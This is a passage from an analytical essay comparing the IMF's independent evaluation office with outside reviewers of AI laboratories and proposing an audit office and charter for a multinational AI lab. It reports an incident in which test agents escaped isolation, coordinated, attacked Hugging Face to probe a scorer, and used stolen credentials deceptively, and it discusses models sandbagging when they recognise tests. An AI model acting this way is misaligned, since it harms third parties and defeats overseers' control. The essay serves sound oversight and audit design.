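The panels have given the IEO contradictory advice about its recommendations, changing direction twice in little more than ten years. Ocampo and colleagues thought the recommendations had become too concerned with process, and wanted the evaluators to name the result and let management decide how to achieve it. Kaberuka's panel later found some recommendations too general and asked for practical, measurable ones. García-Silva and colleagues then wanted recommendations to be strategic again, and management to supply the detail in its plans.

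### How the World Bank tracks recommendations

The World Bank's management reports each year on recommendations from the Independent Evaluation Group (IEG) in a document called the Management Action Record. The IEG then checks management's evidence and judges how far the Bank has moved towards the outcomes the evaluators intended, which is a more useful question than the one the IMF's auditors ask. The IEG published its latest check, covering management's report for the financial year 2025, in January 2026 (Independent Evaluation Group, 2026).

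A Bank manager therefore has to produce evidence of results, while an IMF department can close an action by issuing the promised paper. Under the Bank's system, however, the IEG judges whether its own advice worked. It may be tempted to exaggerate progress to look influential, or to insist that management follow advice that turned out to be wrong.

The IEG has also had difficulty getting the Bank to act. Devex's *World Bank failing to follow watchdog advice, says IEG report* describes two changes made while Caroline Heider ran the office. Managers could update their action plans as projects developed, and the IEG began a trial of collecting the Bank's comments on draft recommendations. Heider thought this would provide feedback sooner and denied that it would let managers dictate the recommendations.

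These changes were in line with the 2015 panel's complaint that the IEG was isolated. But a manager who sees a draft can help make a recommendation more practical, or can persuade the evaluators to drop it because it is inconvenient. The Board would have difficulty telling which had happened if it saw only the final version.

### Weak boards or weak recommendations?

One explanation for the IEO's limited influence is that its recommendations aren't good enough. The 2011 evaluation suggested encouraging staff to be more candid about what they don't know, and the Board agreed with management that this was vague. In the survey for the 2024 review, only about a third of IMF staff agreed that the IEO's recommendations met the usual management tests of being specific and practical. More than 60 percent thought the office should do more to win staff over. Few staff replied, and people may be quick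 to find fault with advice that gives them extra work. But the 2018 panel had made a similar criticism after interviewing a wide range of people.

Unclear wording was probably not the main problem, since clearer wording does not seem to have led to more change. After 2018 the IEO tried to make its recommendations more specific, and management did the same with its plans. Staff have since completed actions faster. But Bal Gündüz found that the plans written after the change contained no actions aimed at outcomes and consisted mostly of shallow ones, while the evaluators' recommendations had become more ambitious. The clearer plans seem to have helped staff complete the actions, partly because the plans committed them to less.

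The other explanation is that the Board lacks the will to press management. Directors see every plan before they approve it, and the IEO tells them where a plan falls short. They could send more plans back. They also could have kept the action on mission chiefs open until they were satisfied with the new measure. But the Board has been persistent about some matters. It kept a 2013 action on the regional and gender diversity of senior staff under review until 2025, although the IMF had still not met several of its targets when monitoring ended.

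In *The Politics of Evaluation in International Organizations* (2023), Vytautas Jankauskas and Steffen Eckhard argue more broadly that evaluation is an instrument of power, and they explain an evaluation system's results by who controls it. The IMF's record fits this reasonably well. The evaluators control their reports, which often call for deep change, but management writes the plans for acting on them, and those plans are much less ambitious.

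Some changes are expensive or slow whatever the Board wants, so directors' indifference is not the whole explanation. Staff have been especially defensive about recommendations that needed money while the IMF's budget was not growing in real terms. Actions that involved changing the institution's culture took about four times as long as simple ones. Bal Gündüz's model predicts that the most ambitious cultural changes would take between 16 and 27.5 years. Those figures are well beyond the period she studied, and only eight of the 185 actions aimed at outcomes, so they show little more than that quick results are unlikely.

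The evidence points more to weak pressure from the Board than to poor recommendations. Directors have become better at making management finish what it promised, but they rarely insist that it promise more. They are also responsible for the IMF's budget, so if they endorse a recommendation without funding it, they share the blame when it is delayed.

Bal Gündüz suggests a remedy that would require fairly few resources. When staff draft a major policy paper in response to an evaluation, the IEO would comment on the draft and then tell the Board in writing whether the proposal did what the evaluators had recommended. Directors could still reject the advice, but they would do so knowingly. The statements that the Board supported in 2024 do not cover policy papers.

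## Who examines the technical judgements of AI laboratories now?

Before an AI company releases a model, its staff have to decide how dangerous the model is. They test whether it could help someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon, for example, and compare the results with thresholds the company itself has set. If they conclude that the model is below a threshold, or that its safeguards are good enough, the company can release it. The company usually publishes the conclusion with a summary of the evidence, in a "system card" about the model or in a broader risk report.

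Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also has to judge how much AI is speeding up its own research, because faster research leaves less time to prepare for more dangerous models. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a California nonprofit that tests advanced models, has reviewed the company's reasoning. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied substantially on evidence that outsiders could not see. This evidence included in-house tests of the models' research skills, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey of how staff used the models.

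Turning such evidence into a single figure takes judgement. If AI makes coding four times as fast, and coding used to take half of the researchers' time, their work overall becomes 1.6 times as fast (1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ 4 + 0.5)). If coding used to take two-thirds of their time, their work overall becomes twice as fast. Two competent analysts could easily disagree about how much of the researchers' time coding used to take.

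In its public report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up in its research but put it below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a true figure above two plausible. METR read the private version, calculated that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its central estimate, but only someone with the private figures could tell how close to two that estimate was.

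### Checks inside the company

The directors of an AI company depend on its researchers for information, much as IMF directors depend on IMF staff. One remedy is a committee of directors who specialize in safety, like the one on OpenAI's board, which can delay a release. Its members still need somebody to tell them where the researchers' analysis is weak.

Jonas Schuett, who studies AI governance, proposed internal auditors for this job in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function*, first circulated in 2023. The auditors would be independent of senior management and report to the board. He argued that they could find weaknesses in how a company manages risk, give directors a more accurate picture of the danger, and serve as a contact for whistleblowers. He also acknowledged that auditors can slow a company down, that management can capture them, and that they are useful only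 if they are good at spotting problems.

Schuett's auditors would have a better reporting line than the IMF's Office of Internal Audit, which answers to the Managing Director. They could also read trade secrets that a company would hesitate to show an outsider. But they would mainly check how the company managed its risks, not whether its researchers had judged a model correctly. The public would see their findings only if the company chose to publish them.

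### Outside testers

Companies also invite outsiders to test models before release, typically on terms like those of METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR 2026). OpenAI gave METR the finished model, a version without the usual guardrails, updated answers to a questionnaire about risks, and access to the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it answers. In return, METR signed a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the write-up before METR published it, a veto that IMF departments do not have over the IEO.

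METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are closer to the work of an evaluation office, because they examine the company's reasoning as well as its models. For a pilot review, METR (2025) received internal documents and written answers, and interviewed key employees. For a later review of the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage, METR (2026) read Anthropic's unredacted report and assessed whether the company had good reasons for its redactions. Such reviewers can reach the second depth of review, which is checking whether the conclusion follows from the company's own data, but they still get most of that data from the company.

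Government institutes do similar testing. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI listed the British and American institutes among the testers of its o3 model, along with METR and two other private groups. The testers received early versions of the model and the final candidates for release.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the state of outside assessment in December 2025. Most evaluators could use a model only as an ordinary customer would. Government institutes had sometimes seen more, including chains of thought and internal documents. The institutes don't need the companies' money because taxpayers fund them, but they did depend on the companies' cooperation, which was voluntary.

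### The Hugging Face inquiry

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks got around the controls meant to isolate them and began messaging each other. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked.

These numbers come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). On July 28 METR publicly described what an independent inquiry into such an incident should look like, and the next day it reached an agreement with OpenAI. According to The Decoder, METR wanted investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. It got the transcripts and the interviews, but it could not run the main model, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its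 own researchers. METR had no direct access to the company's systems, so it had to request data.

Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They questioned nine researchers and analyzed more than 70,000 messages and files, plus about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. METR took no payment, but the team used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The report came out on August 26, four weeks after the agreement. The IEO takes much longer, though its evaluations are much broader.

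The original plan was for only two days. OpenAI had picked about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, a method that could easily have missed agents that prepared for it or refused to join. The investigators raised questions about the data and noted the gaps in their drafts, and OpenAI invited them back twice. For the last visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, found with a simple search for agents that had used the main message board.

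The team then checked whether the new set was complete by drawing 100 messages at random and looking for the agent that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its set had produced well over 95 percent of the relevant messages on the board. The check is good evidence because, if missing agents had written a tenth of the messages, a random sample of 100 would miss all of those messages only about once in 38,000 tries. The check could not detect messages that agents had deleted or sent elsewhere. The investigators thought there were few of these, but could not rule out deletions.

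The investigators had more trouble reading the material they had. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words), so they used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis. It overlooked a large amount of data for one chart and reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. Its analysis also tended to reflect the point of view of the agents being studied. When one agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change under an innocent description, the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. About 5 percent of the agents in the attack had also been running on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the investigators could not rule out that it was misleading them. The IEO would have a similar problem if it had to rely on the economists under review to summarize their own emails.

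The agreement also excluded OpenAI's decisions from the inquiry. The seven questions it allowed were mostly about what the agents did, what they were told and how they reasoned. It did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how good OpenAI's own investigation was or how the behavior arose in training.

This excluded arguably the most important technical judgement in the affair, OpenAI's conclusion that it was safe to resume testing. On June 26 agents had gained administrator access to the internal software store that they later used for their messages. In early July OpenAI paused several tests, worked on the flaw and switched to a fresh copy of the store. It approved a restart on July 7, and the attack on Hugging Face began four days later. METR recounts these events, partly on OpenAI's word, but does not assess whether OpenAI had good reason to think resuming was safe.

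OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. It limited direct quotations from the chains of thought to 30, although the private version had more than 100, and cut some details of how the main model was trained and used. METR wrote that OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to the report's conclusions. The investigators stood by those conclusions, but acknowledged that knowing the report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident had influenced some of their drafting and editing choices. IEO evaluators, by contrast, keep their access to the IMF even if they annoy its staff.

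OpenAI published its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on the same day. METR had not seen it and did not check its claims. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything.

### Evaluators with a desk in the building

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI soon promised the same. The Hugging Face incident had strengthened the case for this, because the main model behind the attack was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so a test just before release would have missed it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes this argument, and adds that many risks depend on a company's monitoring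 and procedures as much as on the model. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, hoped to become an embedded evaluator itself.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly object to these without revealing the redacted material.

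Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic plans three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest do narrow studies and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, started in that tier by reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

The first big test of METR's new terms came on November 5 with its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which returned to the question of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Brinsa reports that most of the METR staff involved thought the company's work on improving its models at well-specified tasks had likely sped up about twofold. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information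 that could help other developers move faster.

That is a legitimate reason, and it will probably recur, because the best evidence about how fast a company is improving its models is often a description of how it does so. METR published a list of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's interpretation as well as its honesty. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can only object in public, because it has no equivalent of the IMF's Board to appeal to.

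OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but thought the terms fell short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. The evaluators get the access OpenAI considers necessary for each agreed study. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards), and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will act more as a contractor than an auditor, because it will study the inner workings of models mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

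Apollo's agreement gives six people four months to test four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests do not elicit subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that any attempt would be visible in their reasoning. A single confirmed attempt would disprove the third claim. The fourth is much harder to confirm, because the evaluators would have to know about subversion that had escaped detection.

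Apollo may publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavorable. Apollo can publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so.

Employees may also hesitate to talk. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One of the two said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. In a proposal published in October, METR had asked for private interviews with staff, a protection IMF economists already have.

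Evaluators' financial independence is also unsettled. Anthropic pays Accenture, the consulting firm it named as its first embedded evaluator, and the two already had a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In an open letter, a group of evaluators objected to embedded evaluators having other significant business with the companies they assess. METR avoids the problem by refusing payment, but few organizations could afford to do the same.

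The table compares these reviewers with the IEO. For METR it shows the terms of particular assignments, because they differ so much.

| Reviewer | Who chooses and pays | What it may see | To whom it reports | May it publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit or board safety committee | The company | Potentially everything | The board | Only if the company agrees |
| METR as tester of GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI chooses; METR's policy is to take no payment | The model, its chain of thought, answers to questions | OpenAI and the public | Only with OpenAI's approval |
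| UK AI Security Institute | The government pays; companies agree to testing | Models before release, sometimes internal documents | The government and the company | Some findings |
| METR inside Anthropic | Anthropic chooses; METR's policy is to take no payment | About what the company's risk assessors see, with exceptions | Anthropic and the public | Yes, with limited redactions |
| IEO | The Executive Board appoints the director and approves the budget | Staff papers and interviews, except the zone of privacy, legal advice and personnel files | The Executive Board | Yes, unless the Board objects in exceptional circumstances |

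METR's reviewers at Anthropic may well see more of the technical work than any earlier outside reviewer of an AI company. But Anthropic chose them and wrote the terms, and could presumably offer worse terms next time. By contrast, the IEO's rights come from a mandate that IMF management can't change.

### Rules and promises

Lawmakers have started to take some of these choices away from the companies. The European Commission has the strongest powers. Under the EU's AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can demand access to the model, including its source code. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a company that refuses. The experts would answer to the Commission, so a company could not end the inquiry by withdrawing an invitation. However, these powers are for checking compliance and investigating serious risks, and don't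 guarantee that anyone will routinely examine the judgement behind each release.

Illinois will require yearly outside audits from 2028, though models may change many times between audits. California's approach is a registry of auditors, which could help companies and the public find qualified reviewers. However, being listed gives little indication of how much a company will let an auditor see.

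The White House accord that leading AI companies signed in September 2026 is voluntary. It covers internal controls, a board committee and an independent outside auditor or evaluator. CNBC pointed out that the companies' plans left open who would fund these outsiders, what access they would have and to whom they would report. The accord has still had some effect, since OpenAI presented its November agreements as fulfilling it. But the accord's loose wording can make it easy for a company to claim that it has complied, and Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger promise of employee-level access.

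### The case for stronger outside audits

Brundage and colleagues think publishing more information can't solve the problem, because some safety evidence has to stay secret and most readers could not interpret it. They want independent auditors to see a company's secret evidence, verify its claims and publish conclusions that others can rely on. The auditors would examine the whole company, including how it uses models internally and makes decisions about safety.

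Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the first, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. They count METR's review of an earlier Anthropic sabotage report among the first examples. At the second level, auditors see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and look at risks across the organization. At the fourth, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the leading developers, and acknowledge that the top two are not yet feasible.

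METR's inquiry at OpenAI shows why the levels matter. The investigators tested whether their transcripts were complete, but relied on OpenAI's assurance that nobody had redacted them. Relying on that assurance is reasonable in a report on an incident the company has already admitted, but would be unwise if the company had something to hide.

Brundage and colleagues would leave most of the auditing to private organizations, with governments setting standards and punishing negligent auditors. They doubt that governments can hire enough experts or keep up with the technology, and they don't want one institution to have too much power over AI. But they recognize the danger, shown by the collapses of Enron and Wirecard, of auditors who depend on a few large clients. AI auditors would have very few potential clients. Their proposed safeguards include disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods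 for people who move between companies and auditors, standard contracts that make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor, and a public body to supervise the auditors.

Several of the paper's many contributors work for METR, Apollo and other organizations that could expect more work under these proposals. The contributors therefore have less reason to examine whether private auditors would challenge the companies that give them access. This doesn't make the argument wrong, and the paper openly acknowledges the risk that audits become a formality.

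Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific safety claims for evaluators to confirm or disprove. This makes it harder for a company to avoid scrutiny with a vague conclusion such as "the risk is low". It also lets the company keep some control over what evaluators examine, because if they test only its claims, they may miss a danger it didn't mention. In the Hugging Face case, the useful claim to test would have been that OpenAI could safely restart its experiments on July 7. To test it, evaluators would have had to be in the building before the restart, with the right to ask about it.

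## Could a technical audit office do the same for an AI laboratory owned by several governments?

No group of governments appears to own a working frontier AI laboratory, but seven European countries plan something similar. France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) on December 2, 2026. According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*, the countries plan to pool computing time in a public consortium, which will be the shareholder of a nonprofit laboratory. Neither body legally existed at the launch, and the organizers expect to begin operations in the second quarter of 2027.

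EFAI will probably not build the most capable models, at least at first. The governments are considering an allowance of 100 million graphics-processor hours a year, equivalent to about 11,400 processors running continuously. Private companies were already building clusters of more than 100,000 AI chips in early 2025. Libnanews mentions an advisory committee that will help choose the laboratory's leaders and first research topics, but no evaluation office.

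The European Commission has also chosen a consortium to build an open frontier model, but a company leads the consortium, as The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan for multilingual AI dominance through open-source innovation* reports. Frontier laboratories owned jointly by several governments exist only as proposals.

### Two designs for a joint laboratory

Many proposals for a multinational AI laboratory take CERN, the European physics laboratory, as their model. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) finds five concepts of a "CERN for AI" but no consistent view of its form or purpose.

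*Building CERN for AI*, by the European think tank CFG, is one of the more detailed proposals for an AI laboratory owned by several governments. The laboratory would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over the first three years. Representatives of the member countries would sit on the board and decide strategy, while the laboratory's leaders would run it from day to day. Two independent expert boards would report directly to the representatives, so that the representatives would not depend too heavily on the laboratory's staff.

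These experts would have more influence than outside advisers usually do, but they would not be independent evaluators in the IMF's sense. One of the boards would help management write the rules on which models are too dangerous to release, so it would have to criticize its own work if the rules were bad. It would also share responsibility with the laboratory's security director for making sure staff followed the rules.

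*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by the research organization Forethought, proposes a more commercial model. Governments created Intelsat to own a global network of communications satellites. Forethought argues that Intelsat is a better precedent than CERN because people will use artificial general intelligence (AGI) mainly for commercial purposes. It defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people.

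A sequel, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), includes a draft treaty. Nine countries would found the project, and the United States would have 52 percent of the votes. The project would hire one or more AI companies to develop the models. A simple majority would settle most questions, but releasing a model would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The draft calls for extensive testing and a safety policy approved by a two-thirds majority. It does not provide for an independent office to check the tests.

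### Would the auditor's job be secure?

There is no such office to study, so any answer has to be inferred from these plans and from the record of the IMF and the World Bank. That record suggests that the head of an audit office needs a term that is hard to cut short and no prospect of a job with the people under review.

Both would be harder to arrange at a laboratory like the one Forethought describes. Hiring and dismissing an auditor are not on its list of major decisions, so the United States could do either alone. Under the IMF's rule, which requires 70 percent of the votes for dismissal, the United States could no longer dismiss an auditor by itself, but the other members, with 48 percent between them, could not dismiss one it wanted to keep. Giving each founding government one vote on the appointment would be fairer, although the United States might refuse.

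The prospect of a later job is also a bigger temptation for AI auditors than for IMF evaluators. The IMF can bar the director of its evaluation office from joining its staff, and few other employers do similar work. A good AI auditor could go to any of several companies, including the one that developed the model under review. The audit office could reasonably bar its auditors from joining that company, but barring them from the whole industry would probably leave it with few applicants.

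### Access to models, companies and secrets

An auditor could examine the evidence much more directly at an AI laboratory than at the IMF, because the experts there are judging a computer model. The IMF's evaluators could not test what would have happened if Greece had restructured its debt in 2010, but an AI auditor can run the same model again with different instructions, more time or better tools, and compare the results.

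But the auditor would need permission from more people. If a company develops the model under contract, it will want to protect methods that it also uses in its own products. The governments would have to write the auditor's rights into the contract before signing it, when they would have the most bargaining power.

Security measures could also obstruct the auditor. Under Forethought's plan, each of the nine founders would hold part of the encrypted model weights, the numbers that make the model work, and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree to decrypt them. This would make the weights harder to steal or seize. But unless the founders gave the auditor standing permission, any four of them could block a test by withholding their consent.

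*Taking control* (2023) describes an even more closed institution, a single multinational AGI project with an isolated network, security clearances and strict limits on access. If one government issued the clearances, it could exclude an inconvenient evaluator by refusing clearance, and would hardly need to explain why.

The owners might keep secrets from each other as well. Suppose one country's intelligence service discovers that the model can break into a system its own armed forces use. It would want the weakness fixed but might not want to tell the auditor or the other owners. The IMF's evaluators have a similar problem with the Managing Director's private conversations, but they do not have to deal with military secrets.

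Recent events have given governments more reason to distrust each other over AI. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, writes that the US government used export controls to shut down Fable 5, then the leading model, for domestic cybersecurity reasons, and that allies lost access as a side effect. He is a commentator who wrote within days of the event, so his account of the motives may be incomplete. At the summit where EFAI began, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said that the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technology over the past year (Boursorama, *Huit géants industriels européens s'engagent sur des projets*, 2026). An audit office would therefore get access to the model more easily than evaluators get access at the IMF, but would probably find it harder to learn what the owners know about the model.

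### Logs and unwritten decisions

AI researchers leave many records without trying to, because their computers can log which version of a model they tested, what it did at each step, when they changed the code and how much computing they used. Records like these let METR estimate how much evidence about the Hugging Face attack it was missing. Nobody could estimate how much was missing from the IMF's papers on Greece, because nobody had a list of the papers that should have existed.

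Logs are much less useful for explaining people's decisions. They might show that the laboratory ended a test on Tuesday and approved the model on Thursday, but not that a researcher objected on Wednesday and her manager talked her out of it. If they spoke in a corridor, the auditor would have to rely on interviews, as the IMF's evaluators did. Staff may also be able to delete logs or switch them off. The auditor would have better records than the IMF's evaluators had, at least of the tests, but the laboratory would still need to require managers to write down their reasons.

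### Who could redo the work?

An office that can rerun a test needs people who know how to design one. It would probably have to compete for them with groups such as METR and Apollo Research. Brundage and colleagues doubted that governments could hire enough of these people.

The audit office and the laboratory would be competing for the same people. CFG considers competitive pay essential to its plan and notes that hiring restrictions have hampered other European institutions. If the governments exempt the laboratory from civil-service pay scales but not the audit office, good researchers will have an obvious reason to choose the laboratory.

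Funding an audit office need not be the main obstacle in a large project. CFG's laboratory would cost about €11 billion a year. If its audit office received the share of the budget that evaluation receives at the IMF (about 0.5 percent) or the World Bank (about 0.91 percent), it would get about €55 million or €100 million a year. This method somewhat overstates a comparable budget, because much of an AI laboratory's spending goes on computers. Still, €55 million could pay for several dozen well-paid specialists and a good deal of computing.

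EFAI could not afford that. If it spread its first €1 billion or so evenly over five years, the same shares would be €1 million to €2 million a year, enough for only a few people. A small laboratory might be better off sharing an audit office with another institution.

### What the tests can't settle

Even a well-staffed office would face two problems that economists mostly avoid. The first is that a model may react to being tested, whereas a country's debt does not change because an evaluator examines it. Researchers have found that AI models can sometimes recognize a test, and that some behave differently when they do. If a model performs below its ability during tests, repeating the same test a thousand times will make the auditor's estimate more precise but will not correct the error.

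The office would also lack past disasters to learn from. The IMF's evaluators could compare hundreds of growth forecasts with what happened. Suppose that a laboratory has released 20 models and none has caused a catastrophe. If each release had carried an independent 14 percent risk of catastrophe, the chance of avoiding one in all 20 would still have been about 5 percent (0.86²⁰). The clean record therefore rules out only very large risks, while the governments would presumably worry about a risk of 1 percent or less.

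An auditor can use smaller outcomes, such as how soon users got around a model's safeguards or whether the model was better at hacking than the staff had predicted, to check whether the staff's tests tend to underestimate models. This evidence would be much less useful for assessing a danger that had never appeared in any form.

### How long could an evaluation take?

Epoch AI, a research group, combines models' results on many benchmarks into a single index. From February 2024 to June 2026, models that reached first place on the index held it for a median of about seven weeks. The table shows how many seven-week periods would pass during reviews of different lengths.

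| Review | Length | Seven-week periods |
|---|---|---|
| METR's Hugging Face inquiry, from agreement to report | 4 weeks | 0.6 |
| IEO evaluation of a narrow topic (target) | 12 months | 7 |
| IEO evaluation (target) | 18 months | 11 |
| IEO evaluation (average over the past decade) | 23 months | 14 |

At the IEO's new target of 18 months, the lead would typically have changed hands about eleven times before the report came out. The problem would be smaller for a single laboratory, because several companies were taking turns in the lead. If the laboratory released a new model every four months, it would release four or five in 18 months. If governments banned other frontier projects, as Forethought proposes, the owners could set a slower pace. But even then, an 18-month study of whether a particular model was safe to release would mainly be useful as a review of a past decision.

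Slow studies would still be useful for questions that apply to future models as well as past ones. For example, the office could spend a year finding out whether the laboratory's tests usually give models too little time to finish difficult tasks. To inform a decision about a particular release, the office would need to report within weeks, so it could check only a few claims. Reporting in time would be considerably harder than it is at the IMF.

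### Would the owners act on a bad report?

The office would have one advantage over the IMF's evaluators, who usually report long after the vote on a loan. If it reported just before a vote on a release, the governments would have to decide what to do.

Forethought's voting rules would strengthen this advantage. Because a release would need the agreement of six of the nine founders, an auditor would have to persuade only four of them to block it. The United States could also block a release by itself.

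But the owners would have stronger reasons to ignore bad news. Under the draft treaty, members would share the profits in proportion to their investment, so a delay would cost them money. They might also fear falling behind a rival country. If all of them badly wanted the model, a critical report would have few defenders. The governments would probably find it harder to ignore such a report than IMF directors do, but it is much less clear that they would make a better decision.

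### A claim tested at four depths

Suppose the governments have agreed that the laboratory may release a model publicly only if the model completes fewer than 20 percent of a set of simulated break-ins without human help. Management reports that the new model succeeded in 24 of 200 attempts, or 12 percent, and asks the governments to vote on its release in three weeks. These figures are invented.

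The office first checks whether the staff followed procedure. The logs show that the staff tested the same version that management wants to release and chose the exercises before seeing any results. They made 216 attempts and excluded 16 because a simulated server had crashed, an exclusion the rules allowed. The evaluators spend about two days on this check and find nothing wrong.

They then read the records of the 200 attempts and find that the staff's data don't show whether the model's success rate is above or below the 20 percent threshold. The staff had limited how much computing the model could use on each attempt, and in 30 of the failures it was still making progress when it reached the limit. With more computing, its success rate could have been anywhere from 12 percent, if it still failed in all 30, to 27 percent (54 out of 200), if it succeeded in all of them. Chance is a less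 serious concern. If the attempts were independent, the margin of error around the 12 percent result would be about 4.5 percentage points either way, which still leaves it below 20 percent.

For a separate analysis, the office runs the model itself. It allows ten times as much computing per attempt, provides better tools and removes the safeguards, since a determined user might get around them. Half of the exercises are new, in case the model learned the answers to the old ones in training. The model succeeds in 44 of 200 attempts, or 22 percent. The margin of error is now nearly 6 points, so the true figure could plausibly be between 16 and 28 percent.

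The evaluators also disguise some exercises as routine maintenance work, to see whether the model does better when an exercise looks less like a test. It does about equally well, which is mildly reassuring, but it may have recognized both kinds of exercise as tests.

The office can't yet check the claim against actual use, because the model has no users, but it can check similar claims about earlier models. Within six months of release, users of the last five models had achieved on average 1.7 times the success rate that staff had reported. The same ratio would raise the new model's 12 percent to about 20 percent. Five models are too few to prove much, but like the office's own test, they suggest that 12 percent is too low.

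After three weeks, the office tells the governments that the staff followed the rules but that the evidence does not support their conclusion. Its best estimate, 22 percent, is above the threshold, though it can't rule out a figure slightly below it. The governments could ask for more tests, release the model only to customers they have vetted, or release it to everyone and accept the risk. The office also records its own prediction of what users will achieve within six months, so that others can check the office's judgment.

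A board that asked only whether the staff had followed procedure would have approved the release with a clear conscience.

### A short charter

The office could do this work only if it had the necessary rights before management asked for a vote. The charter suggested below is based on the example and on the troubles of the IMF and the World Bank.

1. The founding governments choose the head for a single term of six years. Each government has one vote, and both appointment and dismissal take two-thirds of them. The head may not work for the laboratory or its contractors afterwards.
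2. The office may run any model the laboratory has, with or without safeguards. It may read everything that management's own risk assessors can read, and interview staff in private. The contracts with AI companies contain the same rights.
3. If management refuses a request, a panel of three arbitrators with security clearances rules within five days. If the panel misses the deadline, management hands over the material.
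4. Before each release, the responsible managers write down who made the decision, what evidence they relied on and who objected. The laboratory copies its test logs to a system that its own staff can't alter.
5. The governments set the office's budget for three years at a time. It includes enough computing to repeat the most important tests, and management can't reassign this computing when the laboratory is busy.
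6. The office does quick reviews of about three weeks before a vote, and slower studies of up to a year on the laboratory's methods. Different people lead the two kinds of work.
7. The governments answer each of the office's main findings in writing before they vote. They may overrule the office but must give their reasons. A government that says nothing does not count as agreeing with management.

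The rule on disputes differs most from the IMF's, where the Board has the final say on access and no deadline for deciding. Five days would be too short to settle a dispute over ten-year-old letters, but in a three-week review, a longer wait could let management win because time ran out. Some governments will dislike letting arbitrators rule on their secrets. They could exempt intelligence material, as long as the office may tell all the owners that it has not seen everything.

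Having different people do the quick reviews and the slower studies should help when a quick review turns out to be wrong, because those who approved a test would not be deciding months later whether that kind of test is any good.

EFAI's founders could write rules like these before the laboratory opens and its managers get used to working without them.

### Three objections

One likely objection is that the charter would slow the laboratory down. CFG warns that many public institutions audit small matters too closely and leave large strategic choices unexamined. It also says that added bureaucracy reduced the performance of DARPA, the American defense research agency. Three weeks is also a long time in a field where the leader typically changes every seven weeks.

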